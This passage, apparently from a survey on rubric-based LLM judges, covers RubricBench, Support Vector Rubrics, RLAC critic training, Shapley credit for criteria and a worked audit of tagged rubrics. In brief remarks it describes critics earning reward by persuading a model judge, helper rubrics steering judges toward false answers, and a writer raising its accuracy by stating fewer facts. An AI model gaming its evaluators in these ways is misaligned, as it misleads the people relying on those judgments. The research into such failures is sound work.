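Help can pass all of these checks and still omit the most important requirement. A developer can look for such omissions by comparing the help with expert criteria, as Liu and Wang did for ReVeR.

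*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, including many where the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer combined their lists. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which judges then picked the better response.

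| Judge | No rubric | Rubric by the judge | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Across seven judges, human rubrics beat the judges' own rubrics by 22 to 28 points. Having GPT-4o-mini write 32 rubrics instead of 4 didn't help. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched none of the human criteria.

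One user asked for Java code that would convert every SQL query to work with another type of database. The human rubric required the response to state that covering every case is unrealistic. The model's rubric instead required particular software libraries, which led the judge to prefer a response that falsely claimed to handle every case.

Experts may overlook good criteria, and the comparison also depends on what counts as a match between two criteria. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) found that the same kind of matching score could be about 0.5 or as low as 0.1, depending on how strictly they defined a match. *RubricRAG* (2026) adds that rubrics more similar to human ones don't necessarily lead to better judgments.

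Criteria chosen for their effect on verdicts can come close to human ones in accuracy. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, asked gpt-oss-120B what distinguished the preferred response from the other in a collection of 36,591 pairs. They merged the results into a bank of about 1,000 criteria. For prompt x and responses a and b, the score is

F(x, a, b) = Σ αᵢ(x) · wᵢ · zᵢ(x, a, b)

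Here zᵢ represents which of the two responses criterion i favors and how clearly, wᵢ is the criterion's learned weight, and αᵢ(x) is its relevance to the prompt. A positive score favors response a. Sun and colleagues then added criteria for pairs that the system got wrong or barely got right, and for new responses written to be subtly worse than the preferred one. In use, the system picks six criteria based on the prompt alone.

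On RubricBench, gpt-oss-120B scored 59.0% with its own rubrics, 82.8% with this bank and 83.1% with human rubrics. Four other judges scored between 77.4% and 82.4% with the same bank. With rubrics from Rubric-ARM's helper, gpt-oss-120B scored only 52.0%, below the 55.2% it scored with no rubric.

This is strong evidence that labels can identify good criteria that work for more than one judge. One likely reason is that each weight reflects a criterion's effect on many pairs, so luck matters less than it does for C2's tag, which reflects the effect on a single pair. Part of the gain may also come from similar data, because the training pairs came from HelpSteer3, one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the remaining pairs may still reflect the same annotators' preferences.

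The bank can match the accuracy of human rubrics without capturing their criteria. On 26.8% of pairs, only one of the two led to the right verdict. When a user asked for help polishing a self-introduction, the bank favored a bulleted list of suggestions over a revision, because it had no criterion for whether a response had done the task. It was also 9 points behind human rubrics on safety.

Sun and colleagues did not train a model on these criteria. Skalnes and colleagues offer a way to test, without training, whether criteria would make a good training target. They had a model edit its answers to 105 health questions until the answers met every generated criterion, then scored the edited answers with expert rubrics. Answers edited to meet criteria written by Qwen3.8-27B scored no higher than before, and those edited to meet criteria written by Opus 5 scored slightly higher. Edits that made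 answers fail the generated criteria lowered the expert scores substantially. Such criteria may help detect worse answers even when they are poor training targets.

### Checking claims outside the judge

A program or a reference source can sometimes be used to check whether a criticism is right. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks to train a writer and a critic together. The critic names one likely error in the writer's output, and an outside checker tests whether the error is real. If it is, the critic scores 1 and the writer 0. Otherwise, the scores are reversed.

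An output is fully correct only if it meets every requirement. If R(s, a, c) is 1 when output a for prompt s meets requirement c and 0 when it doesn't, full correctness is the minimum of R over all requirements. Checking every requirement takes a lot of work or is impossible, so the method trains the critic to find one that the output doesn't meet.

For biographies, the critic quotes a suspect claim and gives the number of the sentence that contains it. The checker first confirms that the sentence makes the claim, then compares the claim with Wikipedia. For programs, the critic proposes a test input. The checker runs the writer's program and a reference program on that input and compares the results.

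Eloquence can't help the critic here, and invented quotations like those in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues would fail the first step. When Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed almost six times as many checks. The gains in programming were small, from an average of 55.1% to 56.6% for one model and from 50.8% to 53.2% for another.

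The improvement depended on the checker. When Wu and colleagues replaced its decisions with random ones in a test with Qwen3-4B, the share of correct facts fell slightly below its starting level. With a real checker and a frozen critic, the share rose about as much as in the full method, but partly because the writer stated fewer facts. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts, compared with 21.6 when the critic was also trained.

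A checker can be wrong, since Wikipedia has mistakes and gaps and a reference program can have bugs. It also tests only whether a claim is true, not whether it matters to the verdict, so a misleading selection of true facts would pass.

Many preference labels can't be checked against a reference source, such as whether advice is wise, an essay is well argued or one polite email is better than another. Wu and colleagues expect their method to extend to stories and scientific writing, but they tested it only on biographies, medical topics and code. If a language model has to judge whether a story's ending is dull, the critic can again earn reward by persuading that model.

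### Crediting a single criterion

A tag applies to a whole rubric, even if only one criterion changed the verdict. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide the credit among the criteria when an output must meet all of them to pass. It uses the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, to credit each criterion with its average contribution over all the orders in which the criteria could be added.

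Suppose an output fails k criteria. If we add the criteria to the rubric in random order, the first of those k changes the verdict from pass to fail. Each is equally likely to come first, so each gets 1/k of the credit, and criteria that the output met get none. If the output really is flawed, the share counts as *catch credit*. If it is correct, the share counts as *blame*. Asgari and colleagues give this example with four criteria:

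| Output | Label | Criteria it fails | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flawed | A | 1 credit |
| 2 | flawed | A, B | ½ credit |
| 3 | flawed | B, C, D | ⅓ credit |
| 4 | correct | D | 1 blame |
| 5 | correct | none | |

Criterion A gets 1.5 in credit, and deleting it would let the first output pass. Criterion D gets 0.33 in credit and 1 in blame. Deleting D would correct the verdict on the fourth output without causing any new misses, because B and C also reject the third.

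In one experiment on security reports, handwritten checklists passed about 96% of correct reports, while checklists written by Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 4%, mostly because they required things that were not part of the task, such as advice on fixing problems. When models then reviewed and revised checklists, they deleted 186 criteria. Of these, 78 had each been the only criterion to catch some flawed report, and only 2 were to blame for any wrong verdict.

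Credit for a verdict doesn't show that a criterion is valid. The worthless criterion about digits would earn full credit for rejecting "Greenland, easily". It would get blame only if the labeled data also included a correct response without digits, such as "Algeria, by a little". Zero credit doesn't show that a criterion is useless either, because the labeled outputs may not include the flaw it checks for. The 1/k formula requires a separate answer for each criterion and a rule that a response must pass every one. It therefore doesn't apply directly to C2's judge, which reads the whole rubric and then chooses a response.

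### An audit of 1,000 tagged rubrics

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of responses. Each pair has one rubric tagged helpful and one tagged misleading, chosen from 16 attempts as in C2. The developer wants to know how many of the rubrics tagged helpful deserve the tag, and starts with the check that takes the least work.

| Step | Result | Helpful rubrics left |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the stored shifts | +1.9 for helpful rubrics, −1.8 for misleading ones | 1,000 |
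| Run the same judge again | 240 tags don't repeat | 760 |
| Examine the wording | 90 rubrics give away the preferred response | 670 |
| Try a judge from another family | 240 no longer move the judge toward the label | 430 |
| Swap sides on 200 items | +1.4 toward the truth, +1.1 toward the falsehood | 430 |
| Check facts with software | 10 rubrics rely on false claims | 420 |
| Ask blind raters about 200 rubrics | 70% of those kept are valid, and 30% of those removed | 420 |

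Comparing the stored shifts requires no new judge runs. The shifts are nearly symmetric, as the 16 random rubrics would make them, so luck may explain much of their size. Rerunning the judge removes tags caused by random variation in its answers.

The developer checks the wording by searching for stated answers and training a small classifier to guess each tag from the rubric alone. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rubric text alone predicts judges' verdicts better than chance. If the classifier succeeds, the developer should read the phrases it relies on before deleting anything, because good rubrics may also share a recognizable style.

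The side-swap test requires new rubrics, so the developer runs it on a sample. The test evaluates the helper and doesn't remove individual rubrics. This helper is almost as good at moving the judge toward wrong answers as toward right ones, so a judge shouldn't rely on a single rubric from it for new questions. The developer could have the helper write criteria in favor of each response and show the judge both sets.

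The blind raters assess 100 of the 420 remaining rubrics and 100 of the 580 removed ones. Judging by their ratings, about 294 of the remaining rubrics and 174 of the removed ones are valid. The original tags were right about 47% of the time by the raters' standard. The automatic checks raised that to 70%, but also removed more than a third of the valid rubrics.

Last, the developer pays experts to write criteria for 50 of the items, without showing them the responses. The rubrics the raters approved contain only half of these criteria. The earlier steps could not have revealed the missing half, because they tested only what the helper had written.
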